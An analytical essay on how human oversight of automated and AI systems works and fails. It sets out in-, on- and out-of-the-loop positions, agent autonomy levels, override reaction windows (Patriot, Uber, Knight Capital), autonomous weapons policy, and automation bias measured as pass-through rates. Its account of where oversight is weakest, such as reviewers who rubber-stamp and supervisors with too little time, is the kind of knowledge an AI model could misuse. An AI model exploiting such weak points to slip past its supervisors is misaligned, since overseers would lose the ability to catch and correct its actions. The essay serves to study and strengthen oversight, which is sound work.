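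At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who searches, reads and plans while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. As a *collaborator*, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. As a *consultant*, the user comments on the agent's plan and can pause it to ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it can't continue, needs a password, or needs consent for an action. At the highest level, the user is an *observer*, who can read the log and turn everything off with a single emergency switch.

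Approval is thus the second-highest level of autonomy, but on the three-way scale it is the position where the system can cause harm least directly. The scales disagree because Feng and colleagues rate a whole task, while the three positions apply to single actions. In their example, the approver-level agent chooses datasets and analyses by itself, then later asks the user to confirm that the report should be a casual document with bullet points. The user is in the loop for the format but out of the loop for the evidence, or at best on the loop if she happens to be watching, even though a badly chosen dataset would do more damage than a badly chosen format. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many low-stakes decisions, and ask how developers can keep approvers from consenting without thinking.

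An observer with an off-switch is on the loop if her job is to watch the agent and she can reach the switch in time. However, she cannot cancel one step and let the rest continue.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist agent's user. If the chatbot has to approve each consequential step, the specialist agent has an approver, but no human is in the loop.

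Feng and colleagues don't treat their levels of autonomy as a ranking of danger. They compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's simple approval to do so, and conclude that the risks are similar. They also separate autonomy from agency, as Chan and colleagues do in their factory robot example, and say that agency depends partly on an agent's tools. They propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment, and that the certificate be renewed if either changes. The certificate would therefore describe the agent's level, tools and environment together.

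### Applicants whom no human sees

A system's ratings can also hide differences between the people it affects. Crootof and colleagues imagine a company that uses software to screen every job applicant. The software scans CVs for certain terms and video interviews for traits such as perseverance, and rejects anyone who doesn't meet the criteria. If nobody reviews the results, humans are out of the loop.

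Now suppose the company keeps the software as a filter and gives its recruiters the final decision. Of 1,000 applicants, the software rejects 800 and passes 200 to the recruiters, who choose 50. The company can truthfully say its hiring process has a human in the loop, but no human considered the 800 rejections. The recruiters are in the loop for 200 applicants and out of it for the other 800, so an average of the two positions would not describe how any applicant was treated.

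Reuben Binns and Michael Veale discussed this kind of case in a 2021 article on European data-protection law. As Crootof and colleagues report their argument, a rule about the final decision can miss software that shapes or constrains what the human later decides, as well as fully automated decisions earlier in the process. This matters for the scale because the people who most need a human check may be those whose cases never reach the human.

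However good the recruiters are, they can't recover suitable applicants the software rejects. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are well suited to the job and the software passes 70 of them. If the recruiters recognise 90% of the suitable people they see, 63 get through. Perfect recruiters would raise that to 70, but the software would still have rejected the other 30.

The company could reverse the filter, so that software accepts the strongest applicants and sends all the others to recruiters. A human would then have to decide every rejection, but an unsuitable person could be hired without a human decision. This design is much better for an applicant who fears unfair rejection, although an advertisement could describe both designs in the same words.

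A ranked list is harder to classify. Suppose the software rejects nobody but sorts the 1,000 applicants from best to worst, and recruiters read from the top, stopping at number 200 when they have filled the vacancies. They could have read about number 700, but their job didn't require it. By the same test as for the unattended cancel button, no human was involved in the decision about number 700 unless somebody had the task of checking the bottom of the list.

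### Which human

The phrase "human in the loop" also does not specify who the human is. The *operator* runs the system, the *user* asks it for something, the *reviewer* checks its output for an organisation, and the *affected person* lives with the result. One person can have more than one of these roles. A driver who supervises a self-driving car is both its operator and an affected person if it crashes. A pedestrian hit by the car is also an affected person but has no control over the brakes.

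A system in Michigan shows why the affected person makes a poor safeguard. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to find fraud. The software flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check. It then charged them with fraud and, if they had not replied, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any official being involved. Claimants had a part in this process because they had a chance to answer before losing money, but they were not supervising it and may not have known that a decision was pending.

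A later audit found that 93% of the software's fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. These were different groups of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much human review reduced errors, and 44% is still far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

With an AI agent, the person in the loop is most often the user. If she approves a message that her agent has drafted to a hundred strangers, she may check whether it helps her and overlook how it affects them, since she has little reason to protect them. The system would have the same position on the scale if a reviewer with a duty to the strangers had approved the message instead.

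### What the human is there to do

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often put a human in the loop without deciding what that person is there to do. They list nine possible roles and note that one person may fill several. The right-hand column below adds whether each role depends on being able to hold up an action.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Needs the power to hold up an action? |
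|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adapt a result to an unusual case, or counter bias | Yes, to prevent the harm |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | No |
| Dignitary | Spare people the indignity of a decision by machine alone | Disputed |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | No, though blame without power is unfair |
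| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes; the delay is the purpose |
| "Warm body" | Keep a person in a job | No |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | No |

Only some of the nine roles a human can play concern how directly a system acts, so we learn little about a human's purpose from knowing that she is "in the loop". A doctor plays a corrective role when she changes a software recommendation that assumes blood transfusions are available, because she knows her patient refuses them on religious grounds. A clerk plays a justificatory role when he explains why a claim was rejected, which he can do a month after the payments have stopped.

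Being the accountable party can even harm the human. US road-safety officials found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge. Crootof and colleagues use M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame and so protects a technology and its makers.

Crootof and colleagues call the usual definition misleading, including the version they use themselves to analyse existing law. It concentrates on the individual in a single decision and so obscures everyone else who influences the outcome. For a self-driving lorry, these include the engineers who set its tolerance for risk, the insurers who judge it safer than a driver, the employer who makes drivers use it, and the officials who lay out the streets. Regulators who see only the individual in the decision try to regulate her, although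 the system limits what she can do. They may also appear to have acted without regulating the system or its makers.

This is a persuasive criticism of regulation but a weaker objection to using the positions to measure directness. The engineer who set a threshold, like the manager who approved the bank-account rule, shares responsibility for the stops it causes but can't prevent any of them at the time. Counting her as in the loop would make almost every system a human-in-the-loop system, and the positions would no longer distinguish a payment that waits for a caseworker from one that doesn't.

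Anderson and Fort replace the loop terms with a scale of participation. They rate people from 1 to 3 on *inclusion* (whether the developers regard them as replaceable or unique), *guidance* (whether they merely test the technology or help to design it) and *persistence* (how long their contribution lasts). A safety driver who can do little more than press a red button to stop a self-driving car gets 1, 1 and either 2 or 3. The people who write the car's algorithms may score 2, 3 and 3. The scale is useful for judging whether a company treats people as disposable parts, but the safety driver gets the lowest scores even though she is the only one of these people who can stop the car before it hits a cyclist.

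### The case for keeping three positions

The finer schemes give more information about a system but are harder to apply. Two assessors rating the analysis stage of the benefits software, for example, may well disagree about how much of the work the software does. Feng and colleagues propose to determine an agent's level by running it on test tasks with increasing help from a user until it reaches a set success rate, then examining a record of that help. They acknowledge that the procedure could be costly, since classifying a single agent may take five rounds.

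By contrast, an inspector can run the do-nothing test by leaving a caseworker's queue alone until Friday, without seeing the software's code or needing a theory of human thought. A claimant, a manager and a judge can also understand the result, whereas they would learn little from hearing that a system is at level 6 or has a profile of high, high, medium and high.

People recognise the three terms more readily than they agree on what they mean. A description is clearer if it names the action, and clearer still if it also names the human and the people affected. For example, "Software rejects four in five applicants before any recruiter sees them, and a recruiter decides on the others" is longer than "human in the loop", but an applicant could understand it and an auditor could check it. An organisation that wants to know why its reviewers miss errors can add a stage-by-stage profile.

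By waiting until Friday, the inspector learns only whether the action needs a human. If the payments stop, she still has to find out whether a caseworker who noticed a mistake on Thursday afternoon could have cancelled the action in time, which depends on how long each step takes.

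## When a supervisor can override in time

The caseworker who spots a mistake on Thursday afternoon has to do three things before Friday's payments run: notice that a stop looks wrong, decide whether to cancel it, and cancel it. Her time for this is the *reaction window*, which runs from the first sign that something is wrong to the moment when nobody can stop the effect any more. Her override is real only if

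time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ reaction window

and if she also has the authority to cancel the stop and enough information to tell a wrongful stop from a justified one. If any of these is missing, the payment stops just as it would with nobody at the desk. The office is then in effect out of the loop, even though the cancel button works and the office pays someone to watch the screen.

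Suppose the software posts its list of payments to stop at noon on Thursday and the payments run at nine on Friday morning. The window is 21 hours, but the caseworker has only five of them to work in if she goes home at five. At 15 minutes a file, she can check 20 stops. If the list has 40, the claimants in the second half are no better protected than if there were no caseworker. Posting the list a day earlier would solve this without changing the software. It would not help if only her team leader may cancel stops and he is on leave, or if her screen shows only a fraud score.

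When adding up the time an override takes, the assessor should use the speed of an ordinary person in the supervisor's job. If a distracted caseworker misses an error that an ordinary colleague would have caught in her place, the arrangement still allows a real override. But if ordinary people in that job usually stop paying attention after the first hour, the job causes the delay, and the assessor should count it in the time to notice. Psychologists have long had reason to think that supervising automation has this effect on attention.

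### Ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate industrial plants and aircraft because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She also argued that even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if designers installed it because it weighs more factors than a person and decides faster. At most, she thought, the operator can judge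 whether a decision looks acceptable.

Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of operators who monitored automated systems relied on skills they had learned by hand, which later generations would not have. She also described plants where operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to an alarm has to get the same feel for the process in whatever time is left to act.

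Automation can also shorten the time a supervisor has to override. A controller that compensates for a small fault hides the fault's effects, so the operator may notice nothing unusual until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge thought a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so safely and cheaply. For harder cases, such as an aircraft in flight, where someone has to keep the process stable, she recommended regular practice, by hand or on a simulator. She concluded that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training.

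Bainbridge drew on existing research and ran no experiment of her own. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported one in their 1995 paper, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants worked on a navigation task under five arrangements. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, made suggestions. In the third, which put the participant in the loop, the system carried out its choice once the participant agreed. In the fourth, which put the participant on the loop, it carried out its choice unless the participant vetoed it. In the fifth, it decided and acted by itself.

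The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took and used questions to test their *situation awareness*, their grasp of what was going on in the task. People who had relied on full automation decided more slowly than people who had worked by hand, and they understood the situation less well, although they had taken in the basic facts. Operators lost less situation awareness when they had some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people were receiving answers instead of working them out.

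The result means that a supervisor can watch attentively and still be slow to respond. She may notice a problem at once but take longer to decide what to do than if she had been doing the job herself. However, a laboratory session cannot show how years of monitoring affect a skill, and a navigation exercise is milder than an emergency.

### A minute at a Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and launched in self-defence.

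The inquiry describes the crew as launching the missile, so by the do-nothing test they were probably in the loop. The minute they had was still of little use, because they lacked the information to overrule the software. Their communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so they did not have a full picture of the aircraft around them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

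On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* that the crew were responding to what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and were ordered to ready their launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, without an order to fire. On his account, the crew were on the loop, but readying the launchers in preparation for a decision left them no time to decide whether to fire.

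The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in a January 2005 report. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 fire units deployed, the board estimated that there might be millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. It recommended more operator involvement and control. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

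### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee was at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
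|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Its radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software reclassified her several times and lost her earlier track each time | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognised the danger, then held back any braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow | |
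| 0.02 | | Took the wheel, which switched off the automation |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. At 20 metres a second it would cover that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so braking alone could have prevented the collision only if it began at least 1.4 seconds before impact. That left a reaction window of about 4.2 seconds after the first radar detection. A driver who was watching the road and needed a second and a half to see Herzberg and hit the brake would have reacted within that window. The NTSB likewise found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

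The alert, however, came more than a second after the window closed, so the operator could override in time only if she saw the pedestrian herself. She had full authority to brake and the pedestrian was visible, but she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone and noticed too late.

It is harder to say how much the operator was to blame. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results fit Bainbridge's advice to let the machine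 handle what a human monitor can't.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had much more time. Its router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, that server began sending child orders without recording that the parent orders had already been filled.

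According to the order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against Knight in October 2013, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Everyone was out of the loop for each separate trade, but staff were on the loop for the stream of trades because they could have disconnected the router. The first sign of the problem came at about 8:01, when the system began sending staff automatic emails, 97 in all, that named the router and contained the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before trading began.

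The staff noticed the orders quickly enough but did not know the cause. They tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then began to run on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect the router before investigating. The SEC also faulted the firm for having no automatic control that would stop orders once its total exposure passed a limit. Such a control would not depend on a person who has strong reasons to hesitate before shutting down a broker's main trading system in its busiest hour.

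### Control during the attack, or judgment before it

Weapons can leave a supervisor even less time than cars do, and much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about what to do when there is too little time for anyone to override. One answer is to forbid weapons that don't leave enough time. This is the idea behind meaningful human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It requires a person to have understanding, time and power, which is close to the condition for a real override.

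Human Rights Watch defends the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons so that humans keep such control.

The Pentagon's answer, under its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", is to move the human decision earlier. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he says its drafters deliberately did not require a human in the loop, although defence leaders sometimes cite such a requirement as if it existed. He describes appropriate judgment as an informed decision, made before the use of force by a person who is accountable for it.

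His clearest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a human can track. It then fires faster than anyone could approve. Horowitz locates the human judgment in the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to switch modes. He says the United States rejects "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons allow, let alone unguided ones such as artillery shells, which nobody can call back once fired.

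This is a strong objection to any rule that requires an override until the last second. But an early decision protects people only as long as the facts behind it hold. A Phalanx in automatic mode defends its own ship against incoming threats, and the crew know roughly what else is nearby. Horowitz's harder example is a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. A commander would send them to hunt enemy bombers, and they would launch missiles at any they identified. Much more can change between that authorisation and the missile launch. Horowitz partly allows for this. He expects an autonomous tank to need far more oversight because ground combat is so much more varied, and he finds autonomy easier to envisage where the battlefield is "cleaner".

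The F/A-18 shot down in 2003 shows the weakness of relying on judgment made beforehand. Commanders had deployed the battery and people had chosen its mode, so by Horowitz's account human judgment was present. He relies on testing to guard against such failures. The directive requires the Pentagon to verify that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended, and requires senior officials to review some of the autonomous ones. The missed server at Knight Capital partly supports him, since a second person checking the installation would have helped more than anyone watching the trades.

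Human Rights Watch has little confidence in the reviews. Senior officials can waive them "in cases of urgent military need", and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed one. Human Rights Watch's earlier complaint that the level of judgment is undefined also applies to the 2023 text. That text dropped several references to "control", and an official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

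The vagueness is intentional. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. That is true, and a sensible rule would set different requirements for a naval gun and a tank. But an inspector can't check a weapon against a standard that has no stated test. Meaningful human control has the same problem until someone specifies details such as how long before a strike the last human decision may come and who can still cancel the strike after that.

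### New words or better categories

DiNapoli, the US Army lawyer, would replace the loop vocabulary with a standard of meaningful human control. Like Crootof and colleagues, he objects that focusing on the loop leaves out the people who shape a system earlier. His standard would cover the development, selection and engagement of targets, and the Pentagon could meet it in different ways at different stages. He argues that the department already applies a similar standard, but disjointedly.

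DiNapoli and Horowitz would both drop the loop terms, and both count human decisions made well before a strike. They differ over the word "control", which Horowitz thinks implies too much. But if control can come from choices made during development, DiNapoli's version may permit weapons that Human Rights Watch would ban.

Just Security proposes keeping the Pentagon's three categories and tightening them. One problem is that a weapon's category can depend on orders rather than engineering. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage. A change in procedure could move the drone from requiring an operator's approval to requiring only supervision, with no new hardware for an inspector to find.

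The other problem is that an operator's target selection can become outdated. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a semi-autonomous drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, it is relying on a selection that is 20 minutes out of date, and the label "semi-autonomous" hides that.

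*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the decisions that matter may come before any drone or missile is involved.

### The directive under revision

The Pentagon is rewriting the rule that all these writers are arguing about. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn against a hurried change and ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited the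 ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. US officials were still revising the 2023 text after UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva early that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on *The Washington Post*. The talks also produced a weaker draft of international rules. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), also relaying the *Post*, says that the American and Russian delegations succeeded in removing a requirement that a human verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

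A new edition of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg, points the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then supervise actions rather than approve them. The doctrine cites the speed of future warfare as a reason the military might adopt completely autonomous systems, but that speed also gives a human monitor less time to intervene.

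Officials still give the public the older assurance. One told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes to the directive the principle that a human operator has always been in the loop. Horowitz calls that reading a myth.

Supervision also requires someone assigned to do it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects for a report published in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, although the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the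 officials may learn this later.

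## Advice that people reliably follow

A caseworker can have plenty of time, full authority and the claimant's bank statements, and still approve wrongly stopping the claimant's payments because the software proposed it. Much of the software that affects people's lives only produces a score, flag, ranking or recommendation for a person to weigh before deciding. These *advisory outputs* rank low on any scale of directness because nothing happens until somebody acts on them. But if people nearly always act on them, the software's mistakes take effect almost as often as they would if no person were involved.

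Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it, or to miss a problem that the system did not flag. Counting errors is the easiest way to see how it affects the three positions.

### The pass-through rate

The *pass-through rate* is the share of a system's wrong outputs that take effect despite the human:

pass-through rate = wrong outputs that take effect ÷ all wrong outputs

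Suppose the benefits software proposes 10,000 stops in a year and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. The table compares three offices that use it.

| Position | What staff do about the 500 wrong stops | Wrong stops that take effect | Pass-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Reviewers approve 80% of them | 400 | 80% |
| On the loop | Supervisors cancel 30% of them | 350 | 70% |
| Out of the loop | Nothing | 500 | 100% |

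The office with a human in the loop wrongly stops 50 more payments than the office with a human on the loop, although the first office's software acts less directly. These numbers are invented, but real offices could easily see the same result. Reviewers who must click through 9,500 correct stops may have little attention left for the wrong ones, while a supervisor who only handles exceptions can spend her day on the cases that look odd.

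A poor reviewer is also less useful than she seems. By rejecting 100 wrong stops, she achieves as much as a software update that cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%. If managers rely on her and install cheaper software that is wrong 7% of the time, 80% of its 700 wrong stops still take effect. Those 560 wrong stops are more than the 500 that the better software would have caused with no reviewer. Crootof and colleagues call a version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In this trap, policymakers add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and overlook the new problems that the combination creates.

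### High approval rates

A high approval rate, which critics of human review often cite, proves little by itself. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 stops, 500 of them wrong, and every reviewer approves all the correct ones. A reviewer who rejects all 500 wrong stops approves 95% of proposals, while one who rejects only 100 of them approves 99%. Their approval rates differ by only four percentage points, but the first reviewer prevents all the harm and the second prevents a fifth of it.

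More generally, if reviewers approve every correct output,

approval rate = 1 − error rate × (1 − pass-through rate)

When the software is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its proposals, so a 99% approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. A lower approval rate doesn't guarantee careful review either. If 500 of 10,000 proposed stops are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of the proposals, and so does a reviewer who rejects one in twenty at random. But on average the random reviewer rejects only 25 of the wrong stops and approves the other 475, while also rejecting 475 correct ones.

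*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which proposes rules for using AI in safety-critical work, likewise warns that a record of human acceptance doesn't establish that the result is correct. To measure the pass-through rate, an auditor has to know which outputs were wrong. She can re-examine a sample of approved cases or, as experimenters do, plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If 400 of 9,900 approved stops are wrong, a random sample of 250 will contain about ten wrong ones.

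### Wrong prompts in a flight simulator

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared how people with and without an automated aid handled the same events. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes eighty students using a simple flight simulator, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was not completely reliable, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

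Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), and students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct readings were on the same screen. The aid could not press the buttons itself, so these students were in the loop, with a pass-through rate of 65%.

Even so, the aid was useful. The students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, against 83.7 for those without it. They did better on the 88 events that the aid handled properly (94% correct against 82%) and much worse on the 12 that it got wrong (47% against 99%). At those rates, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it failed in about 20% of events. In practice people would probably trust such a poor aid less, so the real threshold may be higher.

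The students followed the aid even though, on average, they guessed that only about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. Those who noticed more bad instructions tended to follow fewer of them, and those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

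### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists are a harder test of automation bias, since they are trained to find what others miss and have the evidence on the screen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

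| Readers | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the journal publisher's press release, reports that the five readers in the last group had more than 15 years of experience on average. They still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

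These figures come from an experiment, though people often cite them as if they described a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was fake and that its error rate, 12 in 40, was high. The experiment also had no condition without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misgraded on their own.

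In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers recognised a median of 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated less often on these cases when the tool had raised no suspicion.

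Readers missed 61% of the cancers that the tool missed (the pass-through rate), but they would have missed 29% of them without any tool. The tool's influence therefore accounts for at most 32 percentage points. A pass-through rate needs to be compared with how often the same people err unaided, because otherwise errors on hard cases will be attributed to the software.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious, readers cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the tool. One normal mammogram had three marks, yet only two of the ten readers recalled the woman for further tests, compared with six without AI. The tool had scored those marks at 10% to 35% suspicion, and the low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise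 manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. The researchers call the study a pilot. It included far more cancers than real screening would, and every reader saw the cases first without AI and then with it.

Radiologists sometimes accept false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When AI software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the software. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings. A study from Milan, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, found that radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about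 a third of cases.

In ordinary screening, where the software is usually right, readers can do better with it. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised 105,915 people, fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds when AI supported the reading. In a reader study in *Radiology*, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), AI support improved detection, and readers spent more time looking at suspicious areas. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI cut reading time from 21 seconds to 13 and led readers to clear more healthy women, but also to find 7% fewer cancers.

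These results are compatible with the pass-through figures, as in the flight simulator. Software that is usually right can reduce the total number of missed cancers while making radiologists less likely to catch the ones the software misses. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should care about the total. The pass-through rate measures how far the hospital can count on the radiologist when the software is wrong.

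### Advice from language models

A language model explains its advice in fluent prose, whereas the simulator's aid only issued instructions. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed training in the use of AI. Both groups could consult a model's diagnostic recommendations for six written cases, but the researchers put deliberate errors into one group's recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The training evidently did not protect them, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

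Doctors who see a language model's advice do not always take it, even when it is good. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through case descriptions. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The physicians who had the model largely failed to use its better answers, which is a reason to doubt that people defer to software by default.

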